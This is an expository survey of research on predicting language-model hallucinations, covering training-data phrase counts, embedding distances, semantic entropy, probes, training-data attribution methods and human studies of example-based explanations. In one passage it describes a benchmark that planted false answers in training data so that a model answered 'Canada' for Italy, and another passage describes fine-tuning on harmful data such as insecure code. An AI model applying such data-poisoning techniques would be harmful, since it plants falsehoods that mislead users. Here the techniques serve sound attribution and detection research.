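Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, gave the main reason to expect that counting relevant training documents can help predict whether a model will answer correctly. They used models whose training text is public and large sets of quiz questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both, and more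 than 55% when 10,000 did.

Two results suggest that models do worse on questions about rare facts because they saw few relevant documents in training, not because the questions are harder. When the researchers deleted all the matching documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model from scratch on the rest, its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many matching documents. People who could read the relevant background text also did best on the questions with the fewest documents, where the models did worst.

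Larger models still have this problem. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. The models' training text is secret, so the study used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often that text mentions it. It measured error as the share of names on either the true list or the model's list that were not on both. If the true authors are A, B and C and the model gives A and D, three of the four names are on only one list, so the error is 3/4.

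For papers with at most two citations, the error was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The instructions required a list of names, so an assistant that can decline to answer or search the web might do much better.

A model may still have learned a rare fact, though. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four complete author lists to choose from, its accuracy even on the least cited papers was 79% after correcting for guessing. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the largest version was right 92% of the time about frequently mentioned names and 68% of the time about names that occur exactly once in the training text. Some of those questions may have been guessable from the options.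 So a low count is a sign of risk, but a warning based on it will also flag many correct answers.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises a theoretical argument by Kalai and Vempala (2024) that rare facts lead to hallucination. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics gives about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement from the same source is not in the text. A well-calibrated model therefore has to assign roughly that much probability to birthdays it has never seen. The training text doesn't show which of those are true, and most possible birthdays are false, so the model will produce false ones at about that rate or higher. This gives an error rate for a whole type of fact, but a user needs to know whether one particular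 answer is wrong.

### Searching a trillion tokens

Counting phrases at this scale requires an index. Zhang and colleagues used a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Take the six-word text "to be or not to be". The sorted list is:

| Position | Text from that position onwards |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
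| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other in the list. "To be" starts the last two entries, so it occurs twice. To find the first entry that starts with a phrase, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. For 1.3 trillion tokens, that takes about 41 steps.

The researchers then tested whether such counts reveal hallucinations. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because their training text is public. The questions came from three collections. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general knowledge questions that the model has to answer from memory, while in CoQA the answer is usually a short span from a passage that comes with the question. The main results use a strict criterion, under which an answer counts as a hallucination unless it exactly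 matches a reference answer.

For each question, the program counted how often each sequence of one to five tokens appeared and averaged the counts. It also counted the complete answer and key phrases that GPT-4o had picked out. A second version of the score measured how often the last token of each sequence follows the tokens before it, as in a traditional statistical language model.

A single common sequence can dominate a simple average. In one example, a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, the researchers list counts for five of the question's three-token sequences. In the training text, "21, 1848" occurs 4,649 times, "for the Communist" 56,306 times, and "Manifesto", which the model splits into three tokens, 1.6 million times. The average of the five is about 344,000, and 94% of it comes from "Manifesto". The average therefore barely reflects the rarer phrases, where a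 gap in the model's knowledge would show up.

On the two general knowledge collections, counts from the question alone had an AUROC of about 60% for telling right answers from hallucinations. On CoQA, they did not measurably help, which makes sense because the passage supplies the answer. The best single predictor was the model's log-probability, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each token of its answer. This is roughly the equivalent of softmax confidence for text. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its log-probability is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.51.

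### What the counts add

The researchers also trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, with and without the counts. Half of the answers in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy for the larger model.

| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, single threshold | 76.2% | 64.2% | 69.7% |
| Log-probability, decision tree | 75.8% | 55.2% | 70.1% |
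| With counts, decision tree | 77.8% | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Log-probability, neural network | 77.6% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| With counts, neural network | 78.1% | 58.8% | 70.4% |

With the same neural network, accuracy on TriviaQA is only half a percentage point higher when the classifier receives counts. The log-probability of the question may account for some of that gain, because the classifiers with counts received it too. The gain appears larger when the best result in each column is compared with the single threshold, rising from 76.2% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 64.2% to 73.3% on NQ-Open, but that comparison also changes the classifier.

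The NQ-Open result is very uncertain. The standard deviation over five runs was 12.6 points for the single threshold and 6.6 points for the decision tree with counts. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of only about 33 questions, which would explain the spread.

Part of the NQ-Open gain also seems to come from a formatting error. The prompt marked each question with "Q:", and the model sometimes produced this marker instead of an answer. It did so quite confidently, with an average log-probability of −0.38, when asked how many episodes are in a season of the television series *Nashville*. The marker has a distinctive count, so a decision tree could separate 57 of these hallucinations in one branch. A program could catch the same error without an index by checking for the marker.

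These models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to larger models with more elaborate training. The experiment supports a weak link between familiar wording and correct answers, and perhaps a small benefit from adding counts to the model's confidence.

### Frequent answers that are false

On the general knowledge questions, answers that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to be correct, but only among the less frequent answers, which tended to be real names. The most frequent answers were often hallucinations.

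The count measures how common the words are, which has little to do with whether they answer the question. Stock phrases and stray formatting are extremely common but don't answer any question. "London" occurs a huge number of times in any large collection of English text, whatever the question was.

A model can also give a wrong answer because that answer was more common in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this formally as a choice between two candidates, in which the model's general tendency to produce the more common one can outweigh the evidence in the question. For example, a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia has given the more famous city. A check that flags rare answers would have flagged Canberra, the correct answer, and not Sydney.

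Counting the documents that mention both the name in the question and the name in the answer is more informative. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both names, counts for either name alone were no longer related to accuracy. This count is still imperfect, because when they read a sample of the documents that mentioned both names, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

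Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, turned pair counts into a warning and tested it on newer models. Their program works in two stages:

1. Before the model answers, the program counts how often the names in the question occur in a training text of 4 trillion tokens. If the average is below 1,000, it looks the subject up in Wikipedia.
2. After each sentence, it extracts the pairs of names that the sentence connects, such as a film and its director. If a pair never occurs within the same stretch of 1,000 tokens, the program looks the claim up and the model writes the sentence again.

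The smallest OLMo 2 model answered 20.1% of a set of multi-step questions correctly without looking anything up. The best rival method, which uses signals from inside the model to decide when to look something up, raised this to 25.3%, and the two-stage program raised it to 32.7%. Removing the pair check lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and removing the check on single names lowered it by 2.5.

The program also worked on models whose training text is secret, using OLMo 2's text as a substitute. For GPT-5-chat, accuracy on the same questions rose from 50.1% to 59.7%. A substitute may work because large text collections overlap. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that ranking quiz questions by document count gave nearly the same order in each, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

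These figures measure the final answers, after the program has looked things up, so they don't show how many of the warnings were right. Some would be false alarms, since the count could be zero for a true claim if the training text pairs a person with "New York City" and the answer says "NYC". A pair that does occur doesn't prove the claim, because a document can mention a film together with a director who had nothing to do with it. Min and colleagues therefore treat only a count of zero as informative. The method also needs text recent enough to cover the question, or claims about last month's news would trigger warnings.

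Counts helped most where the model's own signals were weakest. Two methods based on internal signals did hardly better than never looking anything up on questions about names that occur at most ten times, but they were competitive on questions about moderately rare names.

### Distance between representations

A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Averaging a text's hidden states gives one embedding for the whole text, and a program can measure how far that embedding is from the embeddings of known texts.

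Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tried this on two single-task models: a news summariser trained on BBC stories and an English-to-French translator. They used Mahalanobis distance, but treated the embeddings as a single group instead of grouping them by class, because a summariser has no classes.

They improved the distance score by subtracting the summary's distance to a large sample of ordinary web text. This corrects for summaries that are so unusual that they are far from both samples. For example, a summary at a distance of 900 from the BBC summaries and 850 from the web sample scores 50, so it resembles general text more than BBC summaries. Another summary, at distances of 700 and 760, scores −60 and counts as familiar.

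The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing between the BBC and other sources, using the embedding of the model's summary. Perplexity, the usual measure of a model's uncertainty about a text, is low when the model gave its own output a high probability.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
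| Chat conversations | 85.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Stories from Reddit | 90.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The model was usually more confident on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles. It sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", an error that an alarm based on perplexity could easily miss.

Detecting the source is different from detecting a bad summary, so the researchers also asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5. They used rank correlation to measure how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched people's ratings.

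| Score | BBC articles only | All sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative distance | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Both, as percentile ranks | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Among BBC articles, distance had almost no relation to summary quality. It became useful only when familiar and unfamiliar articles were mixed, because summaries of the unfamiliar ones were worse on the whole. In this mix, which tests within a single condition leave out, distance added information that confidence did not provide.

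In translation, the relative distance failed to flag legal texts, with an AUROC below 40%. But the model translated them about as well as familiar texts, so there was no need to flag them.

Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on general models such as GPT-3 but did not test it on them. Their summariser had a narrow speciality, so they could use ordinary web text as the contrast. That contrast would not suit a general chatbot, whose speciality is ordinary web text, and it is unclear what should replace it. An average over a whole question also probably reflects the question's topic and style more than whether the model knows the answer.

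However, the hidden states contain information about familiarity. Zhong and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token before the model starts its answer and trained a simple formula to predict a paper's citations from it. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the formula explained 62% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), while the words of the title explained only 13%. When the researchers suppressed this signal inside the model, it made more mistakes on papers whose authors it could otherwise name. The signal could therefore in principle be used to give a warning before the first word of the answer. This would require training on examples of known familiarity, whereas a distance needs only a sample of the training text.

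### Several answers to the same question

Most methods for detecting hallucinations estimate the model's uncertainty rather than using counts or distances, and many do so by asking the same question several times. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) samples several responses and looks for contradictions between them, an approach called self-consistency. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the method assumes that a model with real knowledge gives consistent answers.

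Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, puts a number on the disagreement. Comparing the wording would not work, because "Florence" and "He was born in Florence" are the same answer. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Sample several responses to the question.
2. Use a second model to judge whether each response implies the other. If it works in both directions, they have the same meaning and go into the same group.
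3. Calculate each group's share *p* of the responses.
4. Add up −*p* × ln *p* over the groups.

If six of ten responses give the answer Florence, three give Rome and one gives Ravenna, the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether its answer is right. It needs only one response, so it takes much less compute to run, but it requires labelled answers for training and access to the model's internals. A simpler option is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "True".

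### When the model is consistently wrong

Self-consistency depends on wrong answers varying. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when wrong answers don't vary. They took the model's main answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If the main answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, they called it a self-consistent error. They measured how well each method separated right answers from these repeated errors, and from errors that varied. The ranges cover two sets of questions and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

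| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Asking the model if it is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 86–96% | 75–86% |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training when errors varied, but it was about as good as guessing or worse when they repeated. Its AUROC can fall below 50% because a repeated error has an entropy of about 0, the lowest possible value. Suppose 70% of right answers also have an entropy of 0 and the other 30% vary a little. The error then ties with the 70% and has lower entropy than the 30%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 35%.

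Repeated errors also persist as models grow. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When one Qwen model was consistently wrong on a question, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined it with the first model's probe. When the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors to 79–88%.

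A model can be consistently wrong for at least two reasons, and counts should help detect only one of them. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that has had little training on a question but still gives the same wrong answer five times. Semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for a fact the model knows well. But the names involved would probably be rare in the training text, so a low count could serve as a warning.

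The other reason is that the training text repeats popular misconceptions many times. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 58%, while probes reached 77 to 92%. Counts would presumably do no better than entropy, since the false claim and its key phrases are common in the training text.

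| Wrong answer | Repeated samples | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| A different guess each time about an obscure person | disagree: warning | low: warning |
| The same guess each time about an obscure person | agree: no warning | low: warning |
| A popular misconception | agree: no warning | high: no warning |

Ye and colleagues provide some evidence on the middle row. They asked the largest OLMo 2 model multiple-choice questions about events after its release, so the training text could not contain the answers. It was right about 44% of the time, yet its most common choice made up 79% to 80% of its responses. When asked to check its own answers, it judged them correctly 80% to 84% of the time on material from the training text, but only 53% to 55% of the time on the new events. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only new questions that the models failed to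 answer without the options.

The most practical approach may be to combine several scores. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested uncertainty scores for two Gemini 2.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o on tasks including quiz questions, mathematics and programming. No single score was best everywhere. A small classifier trained to combine the scores beat the best single one in 30 of 32 settings, sometimes with as few as 100 labelled answers. A classifier trained on one set of questions and tested on a related set still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings.

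The gains were usually modest. For programming tasks, the AUROC rose by one or two percentage points, to between 85% and 89%. Long answers were harder, and the best combination reached only 71% on GPT-4o's individual claims about the world's largest rivers. All the scores came from the models' answers, probabilities and judgments rather than the training text, so the study doesn't show whether counts from that text would catch some of the repeated errors about obscure subjects that these scores miss.

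## Tracing a language model's answer to its training documents

Training-data attribution could in principle reveal more than phrase counts, because it traces one particular answer. Suppose a model says that a minor poet was born in Ravenna, and a program lists the ten training documents that most influenced that answer. If several of them give the poet's birthplace, the answer seems to be based on evidence. If they are about other poets, or about Ravenna's mosaics, the model may be guessing.

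This reasoning works only if documents that state a fact reach the top of the list when the model answers correctly and are missing from the list when it answers incorrectly, and neither condition is guaranteed.

### Removing a fact and looking for it

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from a full collection of text, and the other from the same collection without the sentences that support certain facts. If only the first model gets a fact right, it presumably learned it from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should find them.

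The facts came from a set of 7,731 relations between two names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each fact has three wordings, and the model chooses from an average of about 32 possible answers. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in all three wordings. The researchers kept the facts whose two names appear together in at least ten sentences, which left 3,221 for a model trained on English Wikipedia and 601 for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

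For every fact that the full model knew, they removed all the sentences containing both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. They made this exception because deleting every mention of a common name like France would have changed the whole collection.

The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the facts right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got 398 of those right. It also got 158 right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happened because removing the sentences weakened competing answers. For example, a model that has rarely seen "Warsaw" is less likely to give it instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

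That leaves 261 facts that only the full model got right. Some of these may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and used a different data order for each.

They then tested three influence methods, which differ mainly in how they treat curvature. GradSim ignores it and compares the directions of two gradients. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates it from the gradients and gives less weight to directions that dominate the queries. K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. For each fact, each method ranked a sample of 5 million sentences plus the removed sentences for that fact. To isolate the fact, the ranking used each sentence's influence on the right statement ("Paris is in France") minus its influence on a wrong one ("Paris is in Germany").

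Both names appeared in at most 35% of the top ten sentences for the Common Corpus model and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% contained both names and 66% contained only one. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these included one of the right names. A few sentences stated the same relation for a different subject, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about France.

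The full model had learned every one of these facts, but a reader who saw mostly sentences that mentioned only Paris or only France would have concluded that its answers were guesses. A list of training sentences that doesn't state the fact is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

The exact percentages depend on the study's design. Counting a sentence with only one of the names as a miss makes the methods look worse than they are. The researchers had removed many such sentences, and their absence may be part of the reason the second model lost the fact. But each method ranked only about a fortieth of the Wikipedia sentences, with all the supporting ones kept in. If the methods had ranked the whole collection, the share of the top ten containing both names would probably be lower.

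### Grammar is easier to trace

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same experiment on four patterns of English grammar. For the largest Common Corpus model, the table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern being tested.

| Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
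| I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it links a boy to a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself" over "herself". Models trained on less text had a much higher share of exact matches for this pattern. A larger model may draw more on related constructions, which would make looking for exact matches less useful as models grow.

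A model might also learn facts from loosely related text. For example, it might learn that Paris is in France partly from sentences about French ministries and Parisian streets, none of which states that fact. A reader who took loosely related text as a sign of guessing would then mistake an ordinary way of learning for guessing.

For "himself", a plain keyword search scored 100%, better than all three influence methods. The search used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It did poorly on facts, but only because of the subtraction. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels the shared words and leaves only "France" and "Germany" to compare, so the search returned any sentence about France. When the researchers ranked by the correct statement alone, which is closer to how people would search,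 BM25 improved a lot.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Two earlier studies cited by Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence methods often miss the documents that state a fact. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving such documents. Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found fact-supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

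At those rates, a warning issued whenever the list lacks a supporting document would be hard to use. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and the list lacks a supporting document for 45% of the right ones. Then 360 right answers would get a warning. Even if all 200 wrong answers also got one, only 36% of the warnings would be for wrong answers.

A defender of influence methods can reply that a document can state a fact without causing the model's answer. If a thousand documents state the same fact, any one of them may have little influence, like a scan with many near-duplicates. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, provides some support for this reply.

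The researchers first used an older benchmark, in which the supporting documents share many words with the question. They then built a harder one by planting false answers in the training data. They chose 20 pairs of names, such as Italy and Canada, and replaced one with the other in half of the relevant training examples. One altered example gave Canada as the origin of the cheese caciocavallo. After training on these examples, the model answered "Canada" instead of "Italy" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died, a question that was not in the training set. The task was to trace such answers back to the altered examples, which share few words with the questions.

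The table gives the share of relevant training examples that each method ranked in its top 50, for a model with 8 billion parameters. LESS is a gradient method that accounts for how the training algorithm scales its updates.

| Method | Older benchmark | Planted false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 86.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 37.0% | 62.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 25.7% | 62.6% |
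| LESS | 3.6% | 49.1% |

BM25 lost its lead once word overlap no longer helped. However, gradient similarity was no better than comparing hidden states, a much simpler nearest-neighbour search.

Jiao and colleagues also removed the ten highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. On the older benchmark, the retrained model answered 39% of the questions correctly after they removed BM25's choices, and 29% after they removed those of LESS. So LESS did more damage to the model's knowledge, although it had found hardly any of the documents that state the facts. With the planted answers, the model still gave the false answer 27% of the time after the removal of BM25's choices, but only 1% of the time after the removal of those from gradient similarity. (They give no figure for removing ten random examples, so retraining alone may account for part of these drops.)

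Tracing an answer to the training documents that most influenced it helps a developer who wants to delete the cause of a bad answer, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to check an answer, because those documents may not contain anything about it.

The planted answers also show that support in the training data doesn't make an answer true. The model answered "Canada" because its training examples repeatedly put Canada in Italy's place. A perfect attribution method would return those examples, and a program that accepted well-supported answers would accept this false one. Popular misconceptions in ordinary training text would have the same effect.

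In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found less of a trade-off between relevance and influence. They traced whole sentences that a small model had written about subjects from Wikipedia. Since nobody knows which documents such a sentence should be traced to, they trained the model for one more step on the ten passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. It changed by 57% on average with BM25's passages and by 8.9% with TrackStar's, about the same as with random passages (8.8%).

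Their own method trains one copy of the model towards the sentence and another away from it, then looks for the training passages on which the two copies differ most. The passages it found changed the probability by 78%. But the test used only 25 sentences and a version of TrackStar without its adjustment for the queries, so it is weak evidence against TrackStar in general. It does suggest that keyword search can sometimes find influential text as well as relevant text.

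### Different methods, different lists

Different attribution methods would return roughly the same documents if attribution measured one well-defined property of an answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents with every method for each pairing of model and dataset.

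Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. The correlation between gradient methods and embedding models was close to zero. Rankings within a family agreed more, though often only moderately.

They also asked an easier question, whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when methods based on shared words were compared with embedding models.

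Even the high figures may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. Two methods that rank the documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore predict each other perfectly, even though a user who reads the top ten documents would see different ones from each method. This may be partly why the influence function and plain gradient similarity predicted each other well although their rankings hardly correlated.

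Schoenegger and Roth read some of the lists to see what the methods had picked up. BM25 often matched the standard phrases in instructions, while the other methods tended to group documents by what the model does in them. Some lists mixed refusals of harmful requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, which are alike only in that the model is not solving a task. On reading-comprehension questions, a query whose answer was "the passage doesn't say" could retrieve other questions with the same answer.

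A reader could easily mistake such a list for a sign that the model was guessing, since the documents are about unrelated subjects. A program that evaluates answers by their supporting documents could accept or flag the same answer depending on which method was used to find the documents.

### A concept instead of a single answer

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the usual methods are wrong to trace the loss on one particular string of words. The influence function starts from that loss, so any training text that makes those words more likely can score highly. That would explain why "Buenos Aires, October 23." appears in a list of influential texts for a fact about Argentina.

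The method measures a training item's influence on a concept instead of on the loss. A concept here is a direction in the model's hidden state, such as one that separates malicious responses from ordinary ones. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden state is (2, 1), the concept's activation is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The method uses the gradient of this activation in place of the gradient of the loss and leaves the rest of the influence formula unchanged. A training item scores highly if learning from it would make the concept more active.

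In one example, a model trained on hostile opinions gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Tracing the answer with ordinary influence turned up training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept influence turned up data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which is much closer to what was wrong with the answer.

Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Removing the examples ranked highest by concept influence reduced malicious behaviour more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence.

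On real conversations between people and assistants, a simpler method did best. It measures how strongly the concept is active in each training example's hidden state. It uses no gradients, which made it about 20 times faster. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them (67), and a maliciousness score of 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

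These tests concern traits that many training examples share, whereas a fact may depend on a handful of sentences. It is also unclear which concept to use for a fact. A direction for "this answer is true" might work, but that is close to a probe, which already gives a warning without a search for documents. Concept influence could then help explain the warning by finding the training data that made the model sound confident.

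### From a list of documents to a warning

Sindlinger, Jiao, Schoenegger, Berdoz, Kowal and their colleagues measured how well attribution finds certain documents, changes a model's behaviour or agrees with other methods. None used attribution scores to predict whether an answer is false, or compared such a prediction with the model's log-probability. Their results make it look doubtful that attribution can reveal when a model is outside its competence, but they don't settle the question.

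A fairly simple, direct test would be to count how many of the top ten documents for each answer contain both the subject and the answer, then measure how well this count separates right answers from wrong ones. The count would have to beat log-probability, or improve on it when the two are combined. It would also have to beat a plain search for documents that contain both the subject and the answer, which finds all of them without computing a gradient.

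Attribution could still add something to that search, because a document's presence in the training text doesn't mean the model learned from it. The Wikipedia model had learned only 20.5% of the facts whose names appeared together in at least ten sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, in nearly all their settings, the top ten documents contained more of the target text for facts and grammar the model had learned than for those it hadn't. The difference was small for two of the grammar patterns, and the Common Corpus facts showed no clear trend.

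However, they calculated this by tracing the right answer. When a model is wrong, a warning program can trace only the wrong answer, and the top documents for that answer might contain both names for another reason, such as the poet having died in Ravenna.

The strength of the influence might be a better signal than the documents themselves. In simple models, unusually large or small influence can mean that a query lies outside the training data. But Sindlinger and colleagues, like TrackStar, scale every gradient to length 1, which discards its original length. Jiao and colleagues found that methods that ignore length generally give better lists, though Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling for the high rank of very short texts like the Buenos Aires fragment. As with DAUNCE, a program could rank documents by the scaled scores and keep the unscaled ones as a possible warning.

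Any such score also calls for caution. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that attribution scores from completely untrained models were still informative on a range of tasks. Untrained models have learned nothing from the data, so part of what the scores measure must be similarity between the data items, regardless of whether the model has learned from them.

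Outsiders typically can't compute gradients for a commercial model because its developer keeps the parameters secret. In the same study, the researchers trained substitute models on the same data and traced those instead. This worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, but failed when it did not, even if it had learned to imitate the original's outputs.

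All of this assumes that the outsider has the training data, which is seldom public for large language models. A substitute collection may be good enough for counting names, but it can't show which documents the original model learned from, and it may lack the page that influenced the answer. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but a summary doesn't include the individual sentences an outsider would need to find, such as one that gives a poet's birthplace.

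## What people notice when they are shown examples

The argument for showing examples as well as a score is that people will notice when the examples don't fit the input, and so catch problems the score misses.

A person who notices that the examples don't match the input might reject a wrong prediction, recognise that the input is unlike the training data, or trust the model less in general. These effects need to be measured separately. A doctor who rejects every prediction will reject all the wrong ones without noticing any mismatch, and someone can spot a wrong prediction without realising that the input is unlike the training data.

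### Physicians and heartbeats

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied 11 physicians and three medical students. The participants judged single heartbeats from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with help from a network that sorts beats into normal ones and three abnormal types. The network classified 98.3% of test beats correctly, but only about 70% of the two rarest types.

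Each participant used three interfaces. The first showed the predicted type, its probability, and highlights on the parts of the waveform that mattered most to the prediction. The second found the 50 nearest training beats and used their most common label as the prediction. It showed a bar chart of their labels and overlaid their waveforms. The third added an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and watch the neighbours change. Participants saw 12 beats with each interface, four of which had wrong predictions.

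| | Probability and highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the first interface, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. When they were also shown the neighbours, they agreed with right predictions more often, and adding the editor made no further difference. But each figure for wrong predictions comes from only 56 judgments, and individual participants varied a lot. When participants didn't accept a wrong prediction, they often wanted more information about the patient instead of disagreeing, which is still a useful response to a warning.

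The neighbours seem to have helped partly because their labels conflicted. For one beat, most neighbours were labelled normal and the rest supraventricular ectopic, an abnormal type. One participant saw that the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, and that the new beat had none, so they correctly overruled the majority. Visible differences between the waveforms also helped. All 14 participants said they gave a prediction less weight when the overlaid curves varied a lot.

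When shown the probability and highlights, seven participants found reasons to abandon a correct first impression. One was about to call a beat abnormal, saw that the network had called it normal, and then came up with reasons to agree. The highlights confused many participants and may have made that interface worse than a probability alone, so this is not a clean comparison between examples and confidence.

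Participants mostly used the editor to check whether the network responded as they expected. One suspected that the network had called a beat abnormal because it was narrow. This participant stretched the beat and became more confident when its neighbours changed to normal. But this only confirmed that width mattered to the network, and a network can respond to a sensible feature and still give the wrong answer.

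### Examples and displayed confidence

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) compared the two more directly in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. They recruited 709 people online. Each participant saw a photograph with a program's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Half the labels were wrong. Some participants judged everyday photographs from ImageNet, and others judged photographs of 200 bird species.

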